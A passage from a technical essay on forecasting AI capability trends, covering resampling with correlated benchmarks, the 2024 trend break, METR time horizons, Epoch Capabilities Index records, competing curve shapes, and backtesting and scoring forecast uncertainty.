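Drawing whole models makes the resampled frontier too low on average in frontier forecasts, because each model, including those that set records, is missing from about 37% of the draws. Drawing benchmarks instead avoids this problem. Ho and colleagues and Anthropic did this by refitting their capability scales without some of the benchmarks.

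For its time horizons, METR (2026) resamples task families, then tasks within those families, then attempts at each task. This keeps similar tasks together, but METR makes a separate draw for every AI model, which ignores the error that the models share because they attempt the same tasks.

Suppose the choice of tasks gives each of 14 models' horizon estimates an error of up to a factor of two in either direction, with 95% probability, and the errors have a correlation of 0.7. Treating the errors as independent makes the 95% range for the average horizon too narrow, at a factor of 1.2 either way instead of 1.8. It also makes the range for a comparison between two models too wide, at a factor of 2.7 instead of 1.7. To get both right, a forecaster can draw one set of tasks, re-estimate every model's horizon on it, refit the trend, and repeat with new draws.

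Resampling works badly when one source dominates. If a forecaster draws 16 times with replacement from the 16 sources in Costa's record, 36% of the resulting samples will not include METR. The results would then vary mostly with whether METR's data was included. Resampling also cannot reveal a bias that affects every source.

### Simulating all the series together

A forecaster who simulates one shared path for the frontier, for example with a stochastic factor, can add developer, domain and source effects to each simulation. The forecaster can then estimate the probability of any outcome for the group, such as a given number of benchmarks passing a threshold, by counting the simulations in which it occurs.

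Suppose ten benchmarks each have an 80% chance of reaching a target score within a year. If their forecast errors are normally distributed, the chance that all ten reach it is 11% when the errors are independent, 28% when the correlation between each pair is 0.3, and 50% when it is 0.7. Testing the forecasts one benchmark at a time cannot show which correlation is right. Because the correlation is uncertain, the simulations should also draw it from a range of plausible values.

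## Trend breaks, curve shape and the date a threshold is crossed

A forecaster who simulates a shared path for the frontier has to assume how fast it rises, and that rate has already changed once, even though the record is short. A trend break is a lasting change in the rate or form of a trend.

### The break in spring 2024

Ho and colleagues looked for a break by fitting two connected straight lines to the capabilities of frontier models and estimating where they meet. The lines meet in April 2024, though a figure caption gives March. The frontier rose by 0.352 units per year before the break and 0.689 units per year after it. The ratio is 1.95, just short of the factor of 2 that counted as a detected acceleration. Including the sparse data from before 2023 lowers the ratio to about 1.7 and moves the break to mid-2024.

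A forecaster who extended the old slope for three years from the break would have predicted a gain of 1.06 units, while the new slope gives 2.07. The forecast is too low by about one unit, which is a year and a half of progress at the new pace. In Ho and colleagues' conversion to time horizons, one unit is a factor of 40, the difference between tasks that take an hour and tasks that take a working week.

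Ho and colleagues reconstructed a forecast from the data available in September 2024. It was only slightly too low, because it covered a single year and the data already included some months of faster progress. They chose that date as a hard test, since every model that set a record afterward was a reasoning model.

The estimated break comes about five months before those models, but they could still be the cause, because two connected lines cannot represent a sudden jump. If capability jumped in September, the steeper second line would have to start earlier to fit the scores on both sides. Forecasts depend on whether the break was a one-off jump, after which growth returns to its old rate, or a change of slope, after which the faster rate continues. Even a temporary acceleration can leave a large gain. Two years of growth at 0.689 units per year instead of 0.352 would add 0.67 units, almost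 two years of progress at the old rate.

A single line through all the data since 2023 has a slope of 0.55 units a year, a blend of the two rates. Starting from GPT-5's 2.65 in late 2025, it reaches 4.3 units three years later, compared with 4.7 at the faster rate. Ho and colleagues convert their forecast to a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. If a week has 168 hours, their formula gives both ends of that interval, but it gives a central value of about eight weeks, not 17.

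### How soon a break shows up

Ho and colleagues tested how quickly their method would detect a future acceleration by simulating about 60 AI models a year and 30 benchmarks. In the simulation, capability growth sped up at a known date while benchmark difficulty kept rising at a constant rate. Each model had scores on a random quarter of the benchmarks, and scores below 5% or above 95% were discarded. Using only the remaining scores, the method estimated the models' capabilities, fitted two lines to the frontier, and flagged an acceleration if the ratio of the slopes passed a threshold.

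With moderate noise, the method detected a doubling of the rate within two to three months. Raising the noise from half the baseline level to four times that level made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all the models accelerated than when only a quarter did.

In simulations without any acceleration, however, the method raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If one period in ten contains a real twofold acceleration and the method always detects it, the probability that an alarm is real is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 0.38), or about 23%. The method also took almost as long to detect an eightfold acceleration as a twofold one. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

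### Time horizons at three start dates

METR's Time Horizon 1.1, the January 2026 revision of its tasks, reports doubling times for records that start in different years but doesn't estimate a trend break. The last two columns below use the newer doubling times to calculate how long the 50% horizon would take to grow from a working week (40 hours) to a working month (167 hours) or a working year (2,000 hours).

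| Models from | Doubling time in days, old tasks (95% interval) | Doubling time in days, new tasks (95% interval) | Week to month | Week to year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 (162–223) | 196 | 13 months | 36 months |
| 2023 | 165 (129–211) | 131 (107–161) | 9 months | 24 months |
| 2024 | 109 | 89 | 6 months | 16 months |

METR did not retest models from before 2023, so the new-task figure starting from 2019 relies on those models' old results. The choice of start date changes the estimate more than sampling error does. The interval for the new tasks since 2023 ends just below where the interval for the whole record begins.

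In the new estimates, GPT-5 has a horizon of 214 minutes (117 to 480) and Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, has a horizon of 320 minutes (170 to 729). METR narrowed these intervals by doubling the number of tasks longer than eight hours to 31, but human testers had completed only five of the 31. Horizons then became too long for the tasks to measure precisely. The original estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

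The latest figures come from the November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues, who describe capabilities in its title as "getting harder to measure". Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles every 3.6 months. At that pace, the horizon would reach a working month in about seven months and a working year in 20.

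Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to choose between an old trend and a possible new one. In January 2026 she reasoned that the long-run trend implied a horizon of a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent trend was faster, with a 20th percentile of 15 hours and an 80th of 40. But METR's published doubling time since 2024 was then 109 days, which implied about 60 hours. Her median was therefore close to the slower trend, and GPT-6 Astra reached her 80th percentile months before the end of the year. In March, after the result for Opus 4.6, she guessed that the horizon would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's reported horizon of a working week is less than half of that, although newer models may do better.

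The shape of the horizon scale could exaggerate the 2024 acceleration. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how difficult tasks of each length are for AI models and found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from 3 minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range around 2024, so steady progress would have looked like acceleration. Horizon growth should then have slowed again, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025 and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes nine months later. Both horizons are above that range, and the doubling time between them was about 113 days, still much shorter than 196 days.

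### The Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026

The ECI frontier had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. On 9 November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, five points above GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Astra soon joined it at the top. Fable 5.2 is above the earlier trend, but Bogaart and colleagues call its score "just one data point".

A growth rate is usually too high if calculated just after the record jumps and too low if calculated just before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 by definition. By the day before Fable 5.2's release, the record had risen 19 points above that in 15 months, or 15 points a year. A day later, the rise was 24 points, or 19 a year.

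Five points is also not much compared with the measurement error. If the frontier scores were as uncertain as o1-mini's, each would have a standard error of about 1.5 points, and the difference between two independent scores would have a standard error of about 2.1. Two months of progress at the old pace would account for 2.3 of the five points, and the remaining 2.7 would be only 1.3 standard errors.

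A model's score on the index can change as new results arrive. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* lists GPT-6 Astra at 166 points and Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Fable 5.1 was at 166 by late October, and GPT-6 Astra was at 169 in November. Revisions of two or three points equal about two months of progress, so a forecaster has to record which version of the index a forecast refers to.

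Separate evidence points to a second break at one developer, Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises METR's estimate that capabilities there are now advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI systems doing research. It warns in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

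The public frontier does not yet show that the pace of improvement has doubled. If it had risen by 14 points a year from GPT-5 until the end of October 2025 and by 28 a year afterwards, the record would now be about 182. A developer that is catching up with its rivals can improve faster than the frontier, so the two findings are compatible.

### Modelling the break

Suppose the ECI frontier rose by 7 points a year until two years ago and has risen by 14 a year since. Each year has eight evenly spaced records, which scatter around the trend with a standard deviation of 2 points. If the current pace continues, the frontier will gain 42 points in the next three years. The table compares forecasts of that gain, including only errors in the slope.

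| Method | Central forecast | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|
| One line through the last four years | 31.5 | 30–33 |
| One line through the last two years | 42 | 39–45 |
| One line through the last year | 42 | 33–51 |
| Drifting slope | 42 | 30–54 |
| Change-point with an uncertain date | 43 | 38–49 |
| Known slope of 14, with possible future breaks | 42 | 28–70 |

The line fitted to four years of data has the narrowest interval, but it gives the worst forecast because it averages the two slopes. Shortening the estimation window removes the old data but makes the slope less certain. The slope's standard error is proportional to 1/T^1.5 for a window of T years, since a shorter window contains fewer points and they span less time. Halving the window makes the standard error 2.8 times as large. The forecaster also has to know roughly when the break happened, because a one-year window would still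 mix two slopes if the pace had changed six months ago.

A drifting slope avoids choosing a window. In this model, the slope changes by a small random amount at each step, and the fit gives recent data more weight. If the changes have a standard deviation of q over a year, they add an error to the forecast h years ahead with a standard deviation of

q√(h³/3)

The table uses a q of 3 points a year, which adds an error of 1.7 points after one year and 9 after three. This model suits gradual change. It adapts slowly after an abrupt break, and keeping up then requires a larger q, which widens all later forecasts. It also treats slowdowns and accelerations as equally likely, and over long periods it assigns some probability to a falling frontier, which is impossible.

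A change-point model assumes instead that the slope changed abruptly at an unknown date. *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla, 2025) describes a method for estimating that date and its uncertainty. For each possible date, the method multiplies the date's prior probability by the probability of the data if the break happened then, averaged over the possible sizes of the change. It rescales these products to add up to 1, which gives the posterior probabilities. It then collects dates, starting with the most probable, until their total probability reaches a chosen level such as 95%.

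The method detects changes in a series' mean or variance, not in its slope. A forecaster could apply it to the monthly increases in capability, whose mean is the slope. But calculating these increases amplifies measurement noise, and an error in one month's score shifts two successive increases in opposite directions.

Uncertainty about the date of the break widens the forecast because each possible date implies a different slope afterwards. The table assumes a 20% probability of an early break followed by a slope of 13, a 50% probability of a later break followed by a slope of 14, and a 30% probability of the latest break followed by a slope of 16. Averaging over the three dates gives a forecast interval about 60% wider than fixing the break at the most probable date. This interval is still much too narrow if the slope can change again, because a model with one past change-point keeps the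 new slope constant forever.

The forecaster accounts for future breaks by simulating them. In the last row of the table, breaks occur at random at an average rate of 0.25 a year, and each is equally likely to double or halve the slope. There is a 47% chance of no break in three years, so the median stays at 42, but the interval is six times as wide as with the two-year window. The interval extends further above the median than below it because doubling the slope changes it by more than halving does.

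The rate of 0.25 breaks a year comes from one break in about four years, and its 95% interval runs from 0.006 to 1.4, so the forecaster has to choose the rate largely by judgement. Forecast intervals that adapt to past errors don't solve this problem, because they widen only after a break has caused some misses.

### Why pooling detects a break but cannot average it away

Pooling helps to detect a break that affects many benchmarks at once, because a change too small to see on one benchmark can be obvious when it appears on dozens at the same date. Berlind and colleagues prove that when the number of series is large relative to the logarithm of the record's length, their method can find the exact location of a shared change in the means, even if each series changes only a little.

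Correlated noise makes the gain smaller. The standard error of a new slope falls with the 1.5th power of the time since the break and with the square root of the effective number of series. The time needed to detect the break is therefore proportional to

n_eff^(−1/3)

If detecting a trend break takes 12 months with one benchmark, it takes 3.5 months with 40 independent benchmarks. If the errors of the 40 benchmarks have a correlation of 0.3, the 40 are equivalent to about three independent ones, and detection takes about eight months.

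More benchmarks don't reduce the uncertainty about future breaks. If a new training method doubles the pace of progress on all 40 benchmarks, every forecast will be too low, and so will their average. More benchmarks also don't help to estimate how often such changes happen, because their shared history contains only one well-supported break. Pooling can make the forecaster overconfident, because the estimate of the slope becomes more precise while the chance that the slope will change stays the same.

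### From a slope to a date

The time until a trend crosses a threshold is the remaining distance divided by the slope. For example, an ECI of 200 is 26 points above Fable 5.2's score, though no particular ability is known to correspond to an ECI of 200.

| Slope (points a year) | Years to reach 200 | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.3 | February 2028 |
| 14 | 1.9 | September 2028 |
| 8 | 3.3 | February 2030 |

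Slopes of 8 and 20 are equally far from 14, but a slope of 8 delays the crossing by almost 17 months, while a slope of 20 brings it forward by only about seven. Because the time to the crossing is calculated by dividing by the slope, a symmetrical forecast of growth produces a forecast of dates that is skewed late.

The trend crosses the threshold within h years only if its slope is at least 26/h, so the forecaster can calculate the whole distribution of crossing dates from the distribution of slopes. If the slope is normally distributed with an 80% interval of 8 to 20, the probability of crossing is 0.5% within one year, 58% within two, 87% within three and 97% within five. There is also a probability of about 0.1% that the slope is zero or less and the trend never crosses. This possibility makes the average crossing date meaningless, so forecasts should give the median and other percentiles.

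A serious chance of never crossing has a larger effect. Suppose the forecaster sees a 15% chance that progress will level off below 200. The median moves only from 1.9 to 2.0 years, but the 80% interval no longer has an upper end, because more than 10% of the probability is on "never". Calculating percentiles only from the simulations that cross would make the forecast look earlier and more certain than it is.

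The crossing date also depends on the starting level. Fable 5.2's score is a record, and records tend to be above the trend because of lucky measurements or good timing. If the trend is really at 171, growth of 14 points a year reaches 200 two and a half months later than it would from Fable 5.2's score. Measurement error can also make the crossing appear too early, because the first published score above 200 may belong to a model whose true capability is 198. The frontier moves only when developers release models, so a crossing can come months after the underlying trend reaches the threshold. A simulation can include all of these effects by generating future releases and scores and recording when the first score passes 200.

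Anthropic's safety policy defines "dramatically accelerated progress" as a pace twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, with AI plausibly the cause. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) thinks Anthropic has already crossed this threshold, while Anthropic says it may do so imminently. The crossing is especially hard to date because the threshold applies to the slope of progress rather than its level. Deciding whether a developer has crossed it therefore takes the same kind of evidence as detecting a trend break, with the same risk of false alarms.

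### Four curves through the same data

All the break models so far use straight lines. *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis, compares straight-line models with curved ones. It treats METR's tasks like exam questions, giving each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty. A task's difficulty depends on the logarithm of the time people need, plus a random part, because tasks of equal length can differ greatly in difficulty. The main analysis uses the Time Horizon 1.1 data, with GPT-5.2 added.

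The reanalysis estimates the tasks, abilities and trend together, and tries four shapes for ability over time. With the linear shape, time horizons grow exponentially, doubling every 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1). With the quadratic shape, the doubling time shrinks steadily. The power-law shape allows growth in ability to accelerate or slow down, and the data favour acceleration. The saturating shape is an S-curve that approaches a ceiling.

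The four curve shapes fit almost equally well. Their scores for predicting left-out data differ by at most about six points on a log scale, and their calibration on past attempts is nearly identical. But they give very different dates for when the 50% horizon reaches one month and 125 years. The 125-year threshold comes from the AI Futures Project's forecast of when AI could automate coding.

| Shape | One month: mean (95% interval) | 125 years: mean (95% interval) |
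|---|---|---|
| Linear | Sep 2028 (Mar 2028 – May 2029) | Jul 2032 (Jun 2031 – Oct 2033) |
| Quadratic | Nov 2027 (Mar 2027 – Oct 2028) | Dec 2029 (Jul 2028 – Mar 2032) |
| Power law | Jan 2028 (May 2027 – Jan 2029) | Jun 2030 (Dec 2028 – Jan 2033) |
| Saturating | Almost never | Almost never |

A month here seems to mean about 730 hours rather than the 167 hours in a working month. With a doubling time of 4.3 months, a trend starting from Opus 4.5's horizon of 320 minutes would reach 167 hours in September 2027, a year before the linear date.

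The three curve shapes that cross the thresholds give mean dates that differ by ten months at the nearer threshold and by 31 months at the further one. The curves are almost the same over the observed range, which covers about six and a half doublings, from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5. A horizon of 125 years requires at least 15 more doublings.

A quadratic can also be hard to distinguish from a break. In the example where the slope rises from 7 to 14 points a year, a quadratic fitted to the four years stays within 1.3 points of the two connected lines, a difference smaller than the noise. But it predicts a gain of 66 points over the next three years instead of 42, because its slope keeps rising while the second line's slope stays at 14 points a year.

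The reanalysis does not include a linear trend with a break, mainly because each fit takes a long time. Its author still thinks that, on the older data, a break around the first reasoning models looks better than one straight line. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date, but the data hardly changed the prior distribution for that date, so they contain almost no information about it.

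METR defends its exponential trend with an older comparison of curves, fitted to models released from 2019 to March 2025. Exponential growth in the horizon fitted much better than linear growth or hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejects the logistic curve because growth has not slowed. It adds that when the data cover only the early part of a logistic curve, small changes in them can move the estimated ceiling enormously. This is a reason to distrust the estimate, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

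### The exchange with METR staff

A METR staff member replied that the main analysis left out older data going back to GPT-2 in 2019, and guessed that a linear trend or a slightly accelerating power law would fit the whole record best. The author merged the old and new data and refitted all four curve shapes, but their predictive scores differed by only about three points. Adding the older models created a visible kink that no single smooth curve fit well, and the author still preferred to forecast from the newer data.

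The larger disagreement was about 80% horizons. The reanalysis distinguishes a typical horizon, for a task of average difficulty for its length, from a marginal horizon, for a random task of that length. The two are the same at 50% success, but at 80% the marginal horizon is much shorter, because unusually hard tasks reduce the average success rate more than easy ones raise it. According to the reanalysis, METR reported something like the typical horizon and so overstated the 80% horizon about tenfold.

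METR staff disputed this. METR fits its curve to every attempt at tasks of a given length, including unusually hard tasks, so its result should be closer to the marginal definition. For the newest model in the discussion, probably Claude Opus 4.5, the reanalysis gave a typical horizon of about 110 minutes and a marginal horizon of about 5 minutes, while METR's estimate was 42 minutes. A statistician who works with METR had built a similar Bayesian model that also used the marginal definition, but his 80% horizons for recent models were about twice METR's.

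He suspected that the gap came from tasks that no person had completed, for which METR has only estimated times. The estimates are noisy, and he recalled hearing that, for some tasks with both figures, only about 60% of the estimates were within a factor of three of the measured time. In the reanalysis, such errors count as real differences in difficulty, which lengthens the tail of hard tasks and shortens the marginal horizon. His own model separates the tasks that people have completed from those they have not. The author accepted that METR's method does not produce the typical horizon, but doubted that it produces the marginal one either. The tenfold claim is therefore weak, although the two definitions differ.

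The choice affects dates less than horizons. Going from 5 minutes to 42 takes three doublings, or 13 months at the linear pace. The post says that the definition changes forecasts by no more than about a year, but its own results show a larger gap for the linear shape:

| Shape | One month at 80%, typical | One month at 80%, marginal | 125 years at 80%, typical | 125 years at 80%, marginal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
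| Linear | Feb 2029 | Oct 2030 | Dec 2032 | Aug 2034 |
| Quadratic | Feb 2028 | Jan 2029 | Feb 2030 | Dec 2030 |
| Power law | Apr 2028 | Jun 2029 | Sep 2030 | Sep 2031 |

The author also warned that all the intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as exact. ErnestScribbler later estimated the effect using METR's method. Including the uncertainty in those times widened the intervals for the horizons by 14%. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, which would bring a crossing forward by about two months. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but the linear trend takes six and a half years to reach a horizon of 125 years, so even that change could move the crossing by up to eight months.

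### Averaging over shapes

When several shapes fit equally well, a forecaster can average their predictive distributions instead of choosing one. In Bayesian averaging, each shape's weight is proportional to its prior probability times the probability of the data under that shape. If the data barely distinguish the shapes, the weights stay close to the priors.

With equal weights on the linear, quadratic and power-law shapes, the published intervals imply a median date of around late 2030 for reaching a 50% horizon of 125 years, and a 95% interval from about late 2028 to mid-2033. Adding the saturating shape with the same weight changes only the prior, but it moves the median to about the end of 2031 and puts about a quarter of the probability on never reaching that horizon.

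A forecaster should average the shapes' complete distributions, not their mean dates. Averaging the three means gives December 2030, which hides the disagreement between the shapes and leaves out the saturating shape, which has no mean. The quadratic and power-law shapes make similar forecasts, so equal weights count nearly the same forecast twice and give acceleration two-thirds of the weight. To avoid this, a forecaster could first divide the probability between slowing, steady and accelerating growth, and then between the shapes within each group.

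Past scores cannot settle these weights, so they must come from arguments about causes. Limits on computing power and on the further growth of reinforcement learning make a slowdown more likely, while the automation of AI research makes acceleration more likely. In her November post, Cotra says that if the recent acceleration compounds, naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence that research has sped up, but it does not show whether the rate will keep rising, because a break followed by steady growth would produce the same estimate.

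Future results will change the weights only gradually. If the 50% horizon reaches the one-month threshold before March 2028, that will count strongly against the linear shape, and a crossing after October 2028 will count against the quadratic. Any date in between is inside both intervals.

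## Testing and correcting the forecast's uncertainty

Waiting to see which forecasts come true takes years, so forecasters first backtest their methods and widen intervals that turn out to be too narrow. Both steps need many past forecasts, but there are few for AI.

### A fair backtest

A fair backtest gives the method only information a forecaster could have had on the chosen date. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026) dates information by when it was published, not when the event happened. If a developer tested a model in June but published the score in August, a forecast dated July cannot use that score.

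The forecaster also has to freeze the list of benchmarks and the version of each one. The developers of SWE-bench Verified have corrected many faulty tasks over time, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* reports scoring models on 484 of the 500 tasks. OSWorld changes even more. According to Epoch AI, one update changed most of OSWorld's tasks, and a tenth of the benchmark's tasks rely on live web data.

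The capability scale needs the same treatment, because later results change the estimates for old models. In January 2026, Cotra's median forecast on Planned Obsolescence was a top ECI score of 169 at the end of the year. The record was then 154 and had been rising by 15.5 points a year. It is now 174. But since January, the index has grown from 37 benchmarks to 59, and Epoch AI has replaced the fitting method. Some of the five-point miss may therefore come from these changes rather than faster progress.

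Future information can also enter through the forecaster's tools. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) warns that documents often carry the wrong date and that search models have usually learned from later data. A language model may also remember the results. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems* (2026), Claude Opus estimated scores on eight benchmarks released after its training data ended. Ranking AI systems by these estimates put only 2 percentage points more pairs in the right order than ranking them by release date (90% interval −1 to 6).

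The method should then make forecasts from several past dates at several horizons, such as three months, one year and two years. Consecutive one-year forecasts made every quarter overlap by nine months, so they are not independent tests. If the record starts in 2023 and the first year of data is used for the fit, there is time for only about three one-year forecasts that don't overlap.

Each forecast needs two simple baselines, a no-change forecast that repeats the current record and a forecast that extends the local trend. In Cotra's case, the no-change forecast is 20 points too low, while the local trend is only about five points too low. Beating the no-change forecast shows little more than that AI has improved. A pooled model is worth its extra complexity only if it also beats the local trend.

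The fairest way to compare two methods is to take the difference between their scores on the same outcomes, with related outcomes grouped together. Nguyen and Fithian did this for their time horizon models, treating each family of tasks as one group. For most single AI models, the difference was too uncertain to tell which method was better, and only the combined results gave clear evidence. A forecaster comparing trends would group all benchmark forecasts made from the same date.

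### Scoring a forecast

Cotra gave a median of 169 for the ECI but no range. Suppose her predictive distribution had been normal with a standard deviation of 4 points, a figure invented for this example, and that the year ends with the record at 174.

The simplest check is coverage. The 80% interval runs from 163.9 to 174.1, so it just contains the outcome.

The probability integral transform (PIT) is the probability that the forecast gave to values at or below the outcome, which is 0.89 here. The check of the four-axis index used the same idea. PIT values spread evenly if the forecaster is calibrated, bunch in the middle if the distributions are too wide, and pile up near 0 and 1 if they are too narrow. Mostly high values mean that the forecasts were too low, which coverage alone cannot show.

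Coverage and PIT values don't reward sharpness, but the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) does:

CRPS = E|X − y| − ½E|X − X′|

X and X′ are two independent draws from the predictive distribution, y is the outcome, and E means the average over the draws. The first term is the average distance between the forecast and the outcome. The second measures the forecast's spread, and subtracting it offsets part of the penalty for uncertainty. Lower scores are better, and scores have the same units as the forecast. In this example, the CRPS is 5.4 − 2.3, or 3.1 points. A forecast of a single number has no spread, so its CRPS is its absolute error.

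| Forecast | 80% interval | PIT | CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean 169, standard deviation 2 | 166.4–171.6 | 0.99 | 3.9 |
| Mean 169, standard deviation 4 | 163.9–174.1 | 0.89 | 3.1 |
| Mean 169, standard deviation 10 | 156.2–181.8 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| Only the number 169 | – | – | 5.0 |
| No change, 154 | – | – | 20.0 |

The narrowest distribution scores worst because it was overconfident. The outcome falls well within the widest distribution, but that distribution loses a little for being so spread out. The scores differ only slightly, and one outcome is far too little evidence for choosing a standard deviation.

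### How little a few outcomes reveal

If a forecaster's intervals have a true coverage of p, the coverage observed in n independent outcomes has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For 90% intervals and 20 outcomes, that is about 7 percentage points. If a forecaster's 90% intervals really contain only 80% of outcomes, they would still contain at least 18 of 20 outcomes about a fifth of the time. It takes about 85 independent outcomes to reliably tell 80% coverage from 90%.

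With the equivalent of two independent outcomes, the standard error rises to about 21 percentage points. The observed coverage of two outcomes can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so it can never match the stated 90%.

Forty benchmarks scored in the same year may not be much better. Under the formula for the effective number of series, 40 estimates whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to two independent ones. The correlation affects coverage somewhat less, because coverage counts only hits and misses, which have a correlation of about 0.16 if the errors are normally distributed. The 40 intervals are then equivalent to five or six independent outcomes, and the measured coverage has a standard error of about 13 points.

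Opposite errors can also cancel out when forecasts are assessed together. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) analysed 69 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The PIT values of all 69 together were consistent with an even spread, but the forecasts were too low for benchmark progress and too high for computing power and the number of publications. Prieto traced the largest errors on computing power to a temporary rise in chip prices, so they may be of little use for judging later forecasts.

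Even in fields with longer records, the coverage of forecast intervals can vary by horizon and kind of series. *Anticipating Continued Global Fertility Decline via Neural Forecasting* (2026) tested a global neural model on birth rates in many populations. The model's 95% intervals contained every observation in 57% of the populations, but fewer than 80% of the observations in another 6%. For populations with moderately low fertility, coverage of a Bayesian model's 80% intervals fell to about 63% in the last five years of the forecast. Forecasters should therefore report coverage separately for each horizon and kind of series.

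### Backtests on AI benchmarks

David Owen ran one of the first large backtests, summarised in Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023). The backtest covers 36 model sizes from 11 architectures. Owen measured each model's scaled compute, the amount that would have given the same training result with the best balance of model size and data. He then fitted S-curves to the scores of models with less compute and used the curves to predict the scores of models with more.

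Forecasts of overall BIG-Bench and MMLU scores had a mean absolute error of 6 percentage points when extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, which takes about 17 months if frontier compute grows fivefold a year. Errors grew gradually as forecasts extended over larger increases in compute, and steep rises in scores were hard to predict from weak models alone. Scores on single tasks were less predictable than overall scores. More than half of the tasks had errors below 10%, but a few had much larger ones.

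Owen's test separates models by compute rather than date, so a small model released later could help predict a larger one released earlier. The 6-point figure measures the error of the central forecasts. If the errors were normally distributed, it would imply an 80% interval extending about 10 points either side of the forecast, but that interval is a poor guide for single tasks, where errors are occasionally large.

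Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, came closer to a fair backtest. They divided 38 models with scores on six benchmarks into four groups of about equal size, ordered by release date. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. Sloth's tests on held-out models, by comparison, did not follow release dates.

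Each of the six methods starts from either training compute or release date. Two predict the benchmark score directly. The other four first predict a general measure of capability, which is either the first principal component of the benchmark scores or the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a site where people choose the better of two models' answers. They then convert that measure into a benchmark score with an S-curve. The table shows the typical (root-mean-square) error for frontier models, in percentage points.

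| Measure of capability | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct forecast) | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

Forecasting through a capability measure built from several benchmarks gave a third less error than forecasting directly from release date, which is a local trend. This is the most direct evidence that pooling improves forecasts of AI benchmarks, but the comparison had few frontier models, some test periods lasted only two months, and none of the six methods was a no-change forecast. It also scored only central forecasts, so it provides no evidence about calibration.

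### The forecasts for early 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three agent benchmarks for January 2026. They used release dates and Elo ratings because many frontier models lacked the scores needed for the principal component. They made separate forecasts for a simple agent and for the best agents that developers had reported. The results for the best agents come from Epoch AI, and the result for a simple agent comes from gu-log's *SWE-bench February Exam Results Are In* (2026).

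| Benchmark | Forecast | Result | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, best agent | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified, simple agent | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Cybench, best agent | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

Cybench tests cybersecurity skills. RE-Bench tests AI research engineering, and a score of 1 matches a strong human reference solution. The RE-Bench result can only be roughly compared with the forecast, because it covers only five of the seven tasks and the forecast was based on agents that METR had made little effort to optimise. The simple-agent result comes from Claude Opus 4.5 at a high reasoning setting, whereas the forecast assumed no extra inference compute. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that reasoning models could make their forecasts too low.

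The typical error on the three percentage scores is about 16 points, compared with 9.5 for the same method in the backtest. This comparison is rough, because the benchmarks differ and there are only three errors to go on. But the error should be larger when the forecast horizon grows from a few months to most of a year and the training method changes.

The forecast dates were more accurate for the best agents. Pimpale and colleagues expected the SWE-bench Verified record to reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The record was about 81% in February, but Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9% in April, according to the LessWrong post *claude mythos system card preview*. That one release made up for the delay, so the forecast date was almost exactly right even though the score forecast for January had been too high.

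A simple agent was forecast to reach 90% on SWE-bench Verified in January 2028. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) lists a score of 97% with a simple agent on 1 September 2026, so the forecast was at least 16 months too late. On RE-Bench, AI reached a score of 1 about a year before the forecast's central date of December 2026. The 95% interval included the actual date, but it ran from August 2025 to May 2033, so this is only weak evidence that the forecast was accurate.

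### How people did on 2025 benchmarks

Human forecasts are a useful comparison. For *AI 2025 Forecasts*, Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) asked 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025 to predict the best scores at the end of 2025. Many respondents also gave 80% intervals. The table compares their forecasts with the results that Epoch AI reports.

| Benchmark | Best score given to respondents | Median forecast | Result | 80% intervals containing the result |
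|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
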